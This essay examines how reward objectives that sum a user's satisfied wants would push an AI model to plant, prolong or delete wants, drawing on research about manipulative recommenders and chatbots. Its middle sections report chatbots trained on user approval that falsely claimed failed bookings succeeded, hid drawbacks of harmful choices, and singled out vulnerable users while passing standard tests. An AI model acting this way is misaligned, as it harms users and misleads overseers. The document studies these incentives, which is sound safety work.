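| She gets the game after 1 month and loses interest at once | 5 | −5 | 5 |
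| She gets it after 1 month and still wants it at the end of the year | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| She gets it after 12 months | 60 | −60 | 5 |

The assistant gains nothing by making her wait or by keeping her interested. It also gains nothing by being quick, so she may still wait until December.

The repair does not remove the incentive to create new wants. Mara's novel and all her small wants lasted 20 years, so leaving out duration divides the earlier scores by 20. The novel alone now scores 9, the novel with ten small wants scores 39, and the fifty small wants without the novel score 141.

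In one respect it makes the problem worse. When duration counted, a puzzle craze had to last nearly three years before it earned more points per unit of effort than the novel. Now a craze that lasts a week counts for as much as one that lasts 20 years, and supplying puzzles for a week takes the assistant far less effort. The assistant would score highest by leading Mara through one short craze after another, dropping each as soon as it has earned its points.

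*Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) raises a similar problem using a formula with no term for duration. The formula multiplies the strength of each desire a person has at a particular time by how far it is satisfied, then adds the results to give their well-being at that time. In the paper's example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live to more than 70, though she isn't grateful or glad to have lived so long. Her well-being goes up because the desire is already satisfied. She then forms desires to live to more than 65, 60 and 55, and it goes up each time. Hemmerich finds this absurd. If each desire had a strength of 5, Gertrude would have gained 20 points, and she could gain more by forming the same desire about 54 and 53.

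A designer who used a formula like this would also have to extend it from single moments to a whole life. The natural way is to apply it every month and add up the results, but then a want that lasts 12 months is counted 12 times, and the total again depends on duration. To count Mara's craving once, the designer needs a rule for deciding whether what she wants in March is the same want she had in February.

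Hemmerich mentions in a note that if a person has several desires about the same thing, the formula can treat them as one desire with a net strength. We could extend this to Mara's game by treating all her urges to play as one desire and scoring it by the proportion of urges she satisfies. The assistant would then gain nothing by making the urge more frequent. This rule seems sensible for video games, but it wouldn't stop Gertrude, whose desires are about different ages, or an assistant that gave Mara fifty different kinds of puzzle. If we applied it to hunger, sixty years of regular meals would count for no more than winning a raffle that the person wanted to win just as much.

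Pain is a more serious difficulty. Suppose one person has a headache for an hour and another has back pain for 30 years, and each wants the pain to stop with an intensity of 8. If duration doesn't count, both score −8, and an assistant that could cure only one of them would have no reason to choose the back pain. I can't see how to defend this. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen asks whether a pain's clock time or its felt duration is what matters. The answer could change a score greatly, but counting either kind of duration is better than counting neither.

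### Whether long-held wants matter more than fleeting ones

The back pain is a reason to count how long a person goes without what they want, but not to treat a want as more important because it is old, as measure one does. Heathwood found little consensus among desire theorists on whether a want's age matters in this way.

One of Heathwood's examples counts against giving a desire more weight the longer you have had it. For years you want to go skydiving on your 40th birthday, but as the day approaches you come to dread it. Heathwood thinks it plausible that you should not jump, perhaps no matter how strong the old desire was or how long you had it. But if you would then spend years regretting that you didn't, Heathwood allows that forcing yourself to jump might have been in your interests. An assistant that could influence the regret could therefore make either choice the better one for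 you.

On the other side, Mogensen quotes the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who holds that "longer-held desires are more significant". Mariqueo-Russell's main argument for this view is that desire theories are attractive because they tie a person's good to the attitudes that person most identifies with. These tend to be long-standing desires whose strength varies. The desires people feel alienated from are more often strong and brief, such as a recovering gambler's urge to go back to the casino.

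Such an urge may be weaker than it feels, as with the smoker who has quit. But this isn't guaranteed, because the actual strength of desires also fluctuates. If only a desire's strength at the moment of fulfilment counted, finishing a book would do you much less good if your desire to finish it weakened just before you wrote the last page. An assistant scored this way would also learn to wait for desires to peak, and would give Mara her game when she was most desperate for it.

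Mariqueo-Russell's averaging avoids this, but it counts a desire that triples in strength before you fulfil it the same as one that starts strong and falls to a third of that strength. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that if you think the rising desire should count for more, this may be because fulfilling it usually feels better, and most people have a separate desire for good feelings.

Averaging seems to me an improvement, and so does giving long-held desires some extra weight when we judge an ordinary life. A want that has survived twenty years of boredom, setbacks and competing interests probably matters to the person who has it. But a want's age can mislead even without an assistant, since many people have wanted cigarettes for longer than they have wanted things that matter more to them, such as their marriage. Once an assistant is rewarded for making wants last, their age is much weaker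 evidence of what matters to the person, because it depends much more on what the assistant has done.

Mariqueo-Russell concludes that if long-held desires matter more, people have a reason to keep the ones they can satisfy and quickly drop hopeless ones. This is good advice for someone tempted to give up on a second language. It would also suit the assistant very well, because it implies that Mara should keep up her easily satisfied craving for the game and abandon her novel if it looks unlikely to succeed.

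Mariqueo-Russell doesn't go as far as recommending that you acquire new desires just to fulfil them. On this view, doing so would make you better off, but you have no reason to do it. Most people are indifferent between having an extra satisfied desire and not having it, even when the change is as small as swapping one hobby for a cheaper one. The summing objective doesn't distinguish between what would make you better off and what there is reason to do, because it gives the assistant a reason to do anything that raises the score.

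Designers could make a rule that the assistant may sustain old wants but not create new ones. Suppose Mara is losing interest in the game in December and the assistant shows her a trailer that brings the craving back. The assistant has sustained an old want if wants last over time, but it has created many new ones if Heathwood is right that wants occur at instants. The designers have to decide which description is correct before they can say whether the assistant broke the rule, unless they fix each craving's duration at what it would have been without the assistant.

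## Checking whether a trained assistant would learn to change its user's wants

The calculations so far assume that the assistant has a list of what it takes to satisfy each want and how much reward that earns. A real assistant has no such list, so it learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward, and it may never try the behaviour that would earn the most. A designer therefore has to check both whether the best-scoring behaviour includes changing the user's wants and whether training would lead to that behaviour. In simple cases the designer can work out the best-scoring behaviour on paper, but finding out what training produces requires training a system and observing what it does.

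### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually model this kind of learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the software takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function assigns the step a number. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the user judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score 100 when the user is in one state of mind and −100 when the user is in another. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

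Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available technique for learning what people want would produce if somebody ran it on that person now. The function will therefore reflect tiredness and misunderstandings as well as settled wants.

Once θ can change, a designer has to decide whose judgment counts at each step. The real-time objective uses the state of mind the user is in at that step:

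Real-time score = Σ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is what the assistant does, *t* labels the step, and *H* is the planning horizon, or how many steps count. (Carroll and colleagues compare this with objectives that use the user's initial wants, their final wants, or the wants they would have had without the assistant.)

The real-time objective is the closest thing in machine learning to the summing objective. Suppose each step is a month, and *R* adds the intensity of every want Mara holds that is satisfied that month and subtracts the intensity of every want she holds that is frustrated. If she gets her video game after one month and keeps wanting it, the game scores 50 for the year, as it did under measure two. Crediting a purchase with the months she spent waiting for it is harder, because the state then has to include a record of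 her past wants.

The match isn't perfect, because *R* measures how Mara evaluates what happens. *R* could be high because she wrongly believes her novel is selling, but her want is satisfied only if people are really buying it.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is about Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see any. At each step the assistant can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. The first showing scores −100, because the Bob who judges it hates the idea, and each later one scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores:

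−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

With a horizon of one step, this is −100, so the assistant leaves Bob alone. With two steps, it is zero. With three or more, converting him is the best available behaviour, and with thirty it is worth 2,800.

A stronger objection only delays this. If the first showing scored −1,000, the assistant would still gain by converting Bob over a horizon of twelve steps or more. One could argue that Bob's objection should grow with the time he will spend as a conspiracy theorist, since losing ten years to nonsense is worse than losing a week. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers to ensure he was converted, the original Bob could raise his again, and so on without end. They add that the sum assumes we can compare numbers given by different selves, which many philosophers and economists dispute. Both points seem right,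 but a simpler problem is that the original Bob judges only the steps at which he exists, and he no longer exists after the first showing.

Bob's case is partly about beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give another example, set in a cooking game, that is closer to Mara's puzzles. A person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points. The person also gets up to one point for each onion if they like handling onions, or up to one point for each plate if they like handling plates. Someone who cares only about plates can get at most 26 points from a soup, and someone who cares only about onions can get 28. People in this game come to like whatever they do, and each onion they handle moves their taste halfway from where it is to caring only about onions. So the robot has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts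 on the onions. This is a worked example of what the objective rewards, and nobody trained a robot to do it. Changing the person raises the maximum for a soup by only two points, from 26 to 28.

### When an objective rewards influence

To say that an assistant influenced someone, we have to say what we are comparing it with. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline: how the user's states of mind would have developed if the assistant had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes them develop differently. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.) In symbols, for every optimal policy π*:

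P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing)

The assistant has an incentive to convert Bob only if every optimal policy converts him. With a horizon of two steps, converting him and leaving him alone both score 0, so there is no incentive, although an assistant that breaks ties at random might still convert him. With three steps, every optimal policy converts him, so there is an incentive.

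The definition applies whether or not the assistant is aiming at the change. If every best way of organising Mara's mornings happened to make her lose interest in her friends, the objective would have an incentive for influence even if the assistant's training never took her friends into account. The definition also covers good influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in chemistry. So a designer who finds such an incentive knows that the assistant has a reason to change the user, but still has to find out what the change would be.

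Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the real-time objective is certain to create such an incentive. It covers cases with only two states of mind, which we can call *before* and *after*. The user starts in *before*. In some situation that the assistant can reach, one action moves the user to *after*, and the user can never go back. Nothing happens by chance. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

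r̄(π, s′, *after*) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, *before*) > ε

where s′ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never make the change, and ε is a positive margin. If the condition holds, the objective creates an incentive for influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

The assistant will change the user if it can get more reward per step, on average, from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged one. It loses some fixed amount of reward by making the change, including reward it misses along the way. Afterwards it gets at least ε more per step, so the number of steps it needs to recover the loss is roughly the loss divided by ε.

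The condition doesn't depend on how many points the assistant loses at the start. Mara's novel, if she writes it, is worth 9 points a year. Fifty puzzles without the novel are worth 150 − 9 = 141. The difference is 132 points a year, so even if her initial objection took 1,000 points off the score, the assistant would recover them within eight years. An objection helps more if she renews it every year, because it then lowers the average, but as we saw, fifty small wants can also outweigh a lifelong regret.

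Real people have more than two states of mind and sometimes change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, or even Bob, who recovers as soon as the assistant stops. It also describes the best policy, which training might not find. Still, it is a particular problem for the summing objective, because the "long enough" condition is much easier to meet when a system maximises a total over a whole life than when it plans ten steps ahead.

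### How far ahead the assistant looks

Shortening the assistant's horizon is an obvious response, and Carroll and colleagues find that it can help in two ways and do harm in a third.

A short horizon helps because some kinds of influence take time. If the assistant needs twenty conversations to get Mara to love word puzzles, and its training counts only the next five, it can't carry out the plan during training and so can't learn that it works. A short horizon also leaves less time for the gains from influence to outweigh the initial losses, which is why an assistant that looks two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob.

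The harm comes from influence that pays immediately and costs something later. Clickbait is the standard case. A misleading headline gets more engagement than honest news today, but readers become disillusioned and engage less from then on. A recommender that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait to readers who still trust it. One that looks further ahead serves them news, because it counts the loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. (Even the far-sighted recommender serves clickbait at the very last step, when it has no future readers to lose.)

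The effects can also combine. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user earns −10 points in each of the first two steps, then 9 points, then 8, and so on, eventually falling below zero. If we carry the sum forward, influencing the user earns less in total than leaving them alone at horizons of up to five steps, more at horizons of six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen. A designer who tested this system only at five and twenty steps would miss the incentive to influence the user at the horizons in between.

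The most drastic version is a myopic objective, which counts only the current step. It would stop an assistant from building up Mara's puzzle habit for the sake of later mornings. But it would permit any influence that is rewarded immediately, including clickbait and flattery. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories, the assistant would keep feeding them to him. A myopic objective would also work poorly for writing a novel, since nearly everything that helps with a novel brings its benefit later. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is really myopic.

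### Simulated recommender systems

The first experiments used recommender systems, because these already collect reward from people whose tastes they affect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated both the recommender and its users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all the users started at around 130 degrees. The recommender repeatedly offered a selection of items and the user chose one. Users' tastes then drifted towards ones they expected to be convenient, given what was on offer. The researchers also made some tastes easier to satisfy than others, by having users in some parts of the circle choose less randomly so that a recommender could serve them better.

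They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step and another to maximise it over the long run. They then scored each one's choices by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items instead:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
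| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got almost a third more engagement than the myopic one by moving users' preferences away from where they started and gathering them in one region of the circle. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but much less, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

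The third recommender was penalised for the changes it induced. Its training gave equal weight to all three columns, so it lost reward by serving people things that their earlier or uninfluenced selves would not have liked. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalised version, but its other two scores were far better. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the recommender on those scores. It shows that a recommender can learn to respond to such a penalty. Whether users are better off depends on whether the tastes in the last two columns are the right standard.

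A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of the users learned only from their past choices. The penalty still worked. Measured by the users' true tastes, the three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 under the learned model, more than double the true figure. A designer relying on the model would have ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one.

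The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) did much the same with political articles in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Each recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earned reward for clicks. In the simulation, seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, an effect loosely based on studies of social media.

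The recommender learned a three-stage plan. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed partisan users articles from the opposing side, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed these users, who were by then more partisan, what they wanted. It left the centrist alone because it had no way to make that user click more. It also used the plan on new partisan users who had not appeared in training.

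This is the clearest demonstration that a system can learn to accept a loss now to make its user easier to satisfy later. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, but they did not tell the recommender to use it. The recommender didn't need the effect to do well, either. A crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best earned a similar reward. Yet the learning recommender kept arriving at the polarising plan in repeated training runs. The researchers had deliberately used a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, even if that policy is only slightly better than the alternatives. The less reliable methods used in industry might not find it.

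Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a definition that a designer could test. A recommender exploits its influence on users if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. In a simulation, a designer could train the recommender twice, once with that influence switched off, and compare the results. Nobody can switch off the influence in real people, so the test's reliability depends on how accurately the simulation models them.

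### Language models trained on approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from a list, an assistant can say anything. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

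In the setting closest to creating a want, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying a cigarette. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice is enjoyable. That assumption is useful here because the summing objective also gives credit for a new want that the user is glad to have satisfied, even if satisfying it harms them later, unless the harm frustrates enough other wants.

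In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but tried to talk users out of their plans more often.

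These two tactics show why approval is an imperfect stand-in for satisfied wants. Lying about the flight gains nothing under the summing objective, because a user who wants to fly and has no ticket has a frustrated want, however pleased they are. Talking the user out of flying does gain something, because it removes a want that the assistant can't satisfy. If designers could reward satisfaction directly, some of the tactics chatbots learn to win approval would disappear, but changing the user's mind, the tactic that the filter failed to catch, would remain.

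In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement of things like drug use. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. We should expect this from any system that maximises a total, since treating people differently produces a higher total than treating them alike. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little or no difference between this chatbot and the original. Mixing in safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour and made the chatbots look better on the tests.

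All of this happened in conversations of one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Theory and simulated recommenders support the idea that longer horizons bring more influence, but the chatbot experiments neither confirmed nor refuted it. All the users in those experiments were simulated.

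Since then, developers have moved closer to the conditions in these experiments. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns by reinforcement from its users' live reactions. In tests on the real service, this raised the time people spent watching by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for an earlier method that learned from a model of users' reactions. The report argues that live feedback reduces the risk of the system gaming its reward, because it directly reflects what users really prefer. That is a good argument if preferences are fixed, but if the recommender can change them, live feedback reflects preferences it helped produce, and watching time goes up in either case.

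*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training language models on ordinary conversations with users, including each user's long-term history. It also recommends that deployed models keep updating as they talk to people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares systems by the total engagement they collect from a simulated user over ten turns, to test whether the simulation could be used for long-horizon training. None of these systems has the summing objective, but each removes an obstacle to learning to influence users, because it gets its reward from the person it affects, has access to that person's history, or accounts for rewards more than a step or two ahead.

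### How far real people can be moved

Programmers decide how easily simulated users change. The best evidence on real users and their wants comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user through jokes, claims of feelings and personal interest. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

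At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points, but signs of attachment had grown. People became sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Users of those versions also finished the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this pattern as "wanting" diverging from "liking". Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the relationship-seeking versions produced about one more such case for every 23 users than the versions that avoided relationships. A month of these conversations brought no detectable benefit to users' emotional or social health.

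This looks like a mild version of Parfit's drug. The assistant creates a want for its own company, which it can satisfy at any hour with almost no effort. Under the summing objective, the want counts at full strength even as the pleasure fades. Counting only genuine attraction, as Heathwood proposes, might exclude some of it. The result also complicates the lesson of clickbait. With a longer horizon, a system that maximised how much people liked each conversation would learn that the charm wears off, while one that maximised satisfied wants would learn that the wanting grows.

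Sadness at the end of a conversation is only a rough measure of a want, and four weeks is a short time to establish a craving. The trial shows how a relationship-seeking assistant affects people, but not whether training would produce one, because the researchers deliberately made the model seek relationships. Kirk and colleagues do give a reason to expect that training would. Developers commonly train assistants on ratings of single conversations, and people find a relationship-seeking assistant most appealing in their first conversation with it. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the strength that produced the most attachment in the trial.

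Changing people's minds about a particular subject is much harder, at least covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation, held with another group at the end, moved it by 21 points.

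Part of the explanation is that people seldom received the covert message. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never received the message, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. But people whose conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to go on using it, which is a real disadvantage for an assistant that needs its user to stay.

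Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point effect straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show a lasting change. In a side experiment, participants who discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably came to view it more favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly instil any opinion, but weaker evidence about the summing objective. An opinion about a government payment isn't a desire that someone spends time satisfying each day, and people may hold political views more firmly than their indifference to word puzzles. The chatbot was also following a fixed instruction, whereas a trained assistant would keep whatever worked. Most importantly, the researchers chose which opinion to target, but Mara's assistant can choose its own target and drop anything she resists. It doesn't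 need to persuade her about basic income if she takes to crosswords. It can also act openly, since most people would welcome an assistant that suggested a pleasant hobby.

To find out whether its assistant was changing its users' wants, a company would have to measure those wants over time, and people are inconsistent even when nobody is influencing them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others seemed to be answering somewhat at random.

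Surveys of what users want before and after they get an assistant would show many changes even if the assistant had no effect on them. The company would need a comparison group of people without the assistant, and a large one if the assistant affected only one user in fifty. It would also have to ask about wants that nobody had thought of in advance. A survey about Mara's career, health and friendships would record that she had given up on her novel, but it might not include a question about puzzles.

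## Changing how satisfied and frustrated wants are scored

If a company can't easily tell whether its assistant is changing people's wants, it would do better to give the assistant no reason to change them. The easiest thing for the designers to alter is how they combine satisfied and frustrated wants into a total. They could still count every want Mara has, wherever it came from.

To test such a rule on Mara, suppose the assistant could talk her out of wanting to write the novel with 5 units of effort. Helping her write it takes 80 of the assistant's 100 units. A rule that stops the assistant from inventing puzzles won't help Mara much if it leads the assistant to talk her out of her ambition instead.

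### Averaging over wants

Averaging divides the net score by the total weight of all the person's wants, where a want's weight is its intensity times its duration:

Average = (Σ Iᵢ × Dᵢ × Sᵢ) ÷ (Σ Iᵢ × Dᵢ)

The result always lies between −1 and 1, no matter how many wants there are. The novel alone scores 180 ÷ 180 = 1, and so does the novel with ten small wants. The fifty small wants without the novel score 2,820 ÷ 3,180 = 0.89. So the assistant helps with the novel and has no reason to spend its leftover effort on puzzles.

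Unfortunately this works only because nothing else in Mara's life is going wrong. If the novel can't be written at all, she scores −1 without any small wants and 0.89 with fifty, and the incentive is back. A much smaller disappointment will also do it. Suppose Mara wants her estranged brother to ring her, with an intensity of 4, for all 20 years. He never will, and nothing will stop her wanting him to. That puts 80 points of frustration into her life which the assistant can't touch:

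| Plan | Average without the brother | Average with the brother |
|---|---|---|
| The novel alone | 1 | 0.38 |
| The novel and ten small wants | 1 | 0.81 |
| Fifty small wants and no novel | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Novel talked away, 47 small wants | 1 | 0.94 |

When the brother is included, fifty puzzles again score higher than the novel. Adding a satisfied want raises the average whenever the person has at least one frustrated want, as everyone does, because the average is then below 1. The incentive weakens as wants accumulate. Adding one puzzle to the novel raises Mara's score from 0.38 to 0.50, while the fiftieth puzzle in the plan without the novel adds only 0.003. An assistant with effort to spare will still add that puzzle, because it raises the score.

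The last row of the table is worse because talking Mara out of the novel ties for the highest score when she has no other troubles and scores higher than every other option when she has one.

Averaging doesn't stop the assistant from prolonging cravings either. Suppose the video game she craves is the only want counted, and it is scored month by month. If she gets the game after one month and loses interest at once, her average is −1. If she instead still wants it at the end of the year, her average is 0.83, and if she keeps playing for another ten years, it is 0.98.

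Hemmerich, who calls averaging "proportionalism", points out another oddity in a version that scores frustrated desires as zero and subtracts only when people get things they are averse to. Someone whose life consists entirely of such things scores −1. Giving this person a hopeless desire improves the score, because the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same. A designer can avoid this by subtracting for frustrated wants, as the formula above does.

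### Giving no credit for satisfied wants

A more radical rule gives satisfied wants no value but still counts frustrated wants against the total, so the best possible score is zero. Peter Singer once tentatively proposed a similar view, the moral ledger, in which creating a want enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, calls the view antifrustrationism. Fehige assumes that a world is good or bad only because of the preferences in it, and concludes that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference at all.

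"We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," Fehige writes in a passage reproduced in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*. What matters is that the preferences people have aren't frustrated. Promises work similarly. You ought to keep the ones you make, but it would be odd to make promises just so that you could keep more of them.

Under this debit rule, the score is 0 for the novel, with or without ten small wants, and −180 for the fifty small wants without the novel. Parfit's addict gains nothing from the morning injections. In the video game case, the assistant gains nothing by keeping Mara interested once she has the game, and if the designers score month by month, it loses 5 points for each month she waits. This is the only change to the arithmetic that completely removes the reward for planting wants and for prolonging satisfied ones.

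However, Mara also scores 0 if she stops wanting to write. Making her stop takes the assistant 5 units of effort instead of 80, leaving 95 for any other frustrated wants she has. So the debit rule removes the reason for Zinke's preference adjustment machine to create satisfied preferences, but still fully rewards it for deleting unsatisfied ones.

The debit rule makes deletion more attractive relative to helping. Under the summing objective, deletion gained more points per unit of effort only if it took less than half as much effort as helping. Now both gain 180 points, so deletion gains more per unit of effort if it takes any less effort than helping.

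A designer worried about this might try the opposite rule, which Hemmerich calls totalism: credit for satisfied wants and zero for frustrated ones. Here is what the assistant gains from three courses of action under each rule. (Three small wants weigh as much as the novel.)

| Rule | Getting the novel written | Talking her out of it | Planting three satisfied small wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits and debits | 360 | 180 | 180 |
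| Debits only | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Credits only | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Credits alone give no reward for deletion, but they bring back the full reward for planting, and neglecting the novel no longer costs anything.

In every row the first figure is the sum of the other two, and this isn't an accident of the numbers. Getting the novel written turns a frustrated want into a satisfied one. Deleting the frustrated want and planting a satisfied one of equal weight has the same effect on the total. So if the designers score each want separately, by its weight and whether it is satisfied, then

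Reward for helping = reward for deleting + reward for planting

If the designers set both rewards on the right to zero, the assistant also gets no reward for helping. No choice of credits and debits avoids this problem. The designers have to either make the score depend on something else as well, such as where a want came from, or stop using a single number.

Handfield (2011) suggests a view of the second kind in *Absent Desires*, arguing that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. If writing the novel and deleting the wish to write it are exactly equal, as on Fehige's view, the 75 units of effort saved will break the tie. If they are incommensurate, a small advantage on one side needn't settle the choice, just as an extra fifty pounds of salary needn't settle a choice between two very different careers.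 That seems closer to the truth about Mara. But it only makes deletion no better than helping, when we wanted it to be worse, and an assistant trained to maximise a number has no way to represent two options as incommensurate.

#### Objections to the debit rule

Hemmerich rejects the debit rule, partly because it can favour giving up a desire over trying to satisfy it. In Hemmerich's example, Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom, immediately and forever. Apart from that desire, she would have about as many frustrations outside as inside. Since the tunnel carries a small risk of failure and the pill carries none, the debit rule favours the pill, which Hemmerich finds absurd.

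Averaging can also have this implication, although Hemmerich says no other rule does. If all Beth's other desires are satisfied, her average is 1 with the pill and at most 1 with the tunnel, so the risk counts against the tunnel under averaging too.

A defender of the debit rule can answer that losing a desire is sometimes the best outcome. In Zinke's example, Ann wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, and Zinke thinks a parent should try to interest her in painting or sport. That is sensible advice about Ann, but Beth can probably get out and Mara can probably finish her book. The debit rule gives the assistant the same reason to delete a want that takes a lot of work to satisfy as one that is impossible to satisfy.

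A second objection concerns depression. Hemmerich imagines Anna, who has lost every desire and aversion except a desire to lie in bed all day, which she satisfies. Averaging gives her 1 and the debit rule gives her 0, the best possible score under each rule. The credits-only rule and the summing objective do a little better because they give her a low positive score.

Many people with depression want very much to stop being depressed, so they do have a serious frustrated desire. This would be a decent defence of the rule if it only had to describe people as they are. But an assistant following the rule would have a reason to make its user like Anna, which would include removing the user's wish to recover.

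Hemmerich thinks the difficulty is general. If a rule gives no value to new satisfied desires, nothing can improve Anna's life, because she has no frustrated desires to satisfy and giving her some would hardly help. If the rule does give them value, it also gives value to Gertrude's desire, at 80, to live past 70. Tully is more pessimistic, and concludes in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* that modifying the desire theory to deal with depression either fails or leads to other unacceptable results, so no version of the theory is acceptable.

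The objection that bothers philosophers most may be the easiest for a designer to handle. If satisfied wants count for nothing and frustrated ones count against you, a long and happy life with one mild disappointment has a negative score. This seems to imply that the life isn't worth living, which Fehige accepts. Singer suggested allowing for a fixed, normal amount of frustration, so that a life scores negative only if its frustration exceeds that amount, but he conceded that this looks ad hoc.

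Engineers can accept an ad hoc allowance. It doesn't change how the assistant ranks Mara's plans, because they all last 20 years, but it matters a great deal if the assistant can affect how long she lives. Without it, each further year can only add debits, and the assistant has no reason to remind her about a hospital appointment. If her frustrations come to 9 points a year, an allowance of 20 a year makes each extra year worth 11. The designers would need to set the allowance high enough that even a bad year scored above zero, or decide which years they would let the assistant treat as not worth having.

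### Putting every moment on the same scale

The assistant can also raise its score by making wants stronger. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) discusses how to weigh a person's past, present and future preferences. Bricker has to assume that we can meaningfully match the zero and the unit of someone's preferences at one time with those at another, and admits that the resulting air of precision is "somewhat bogus".

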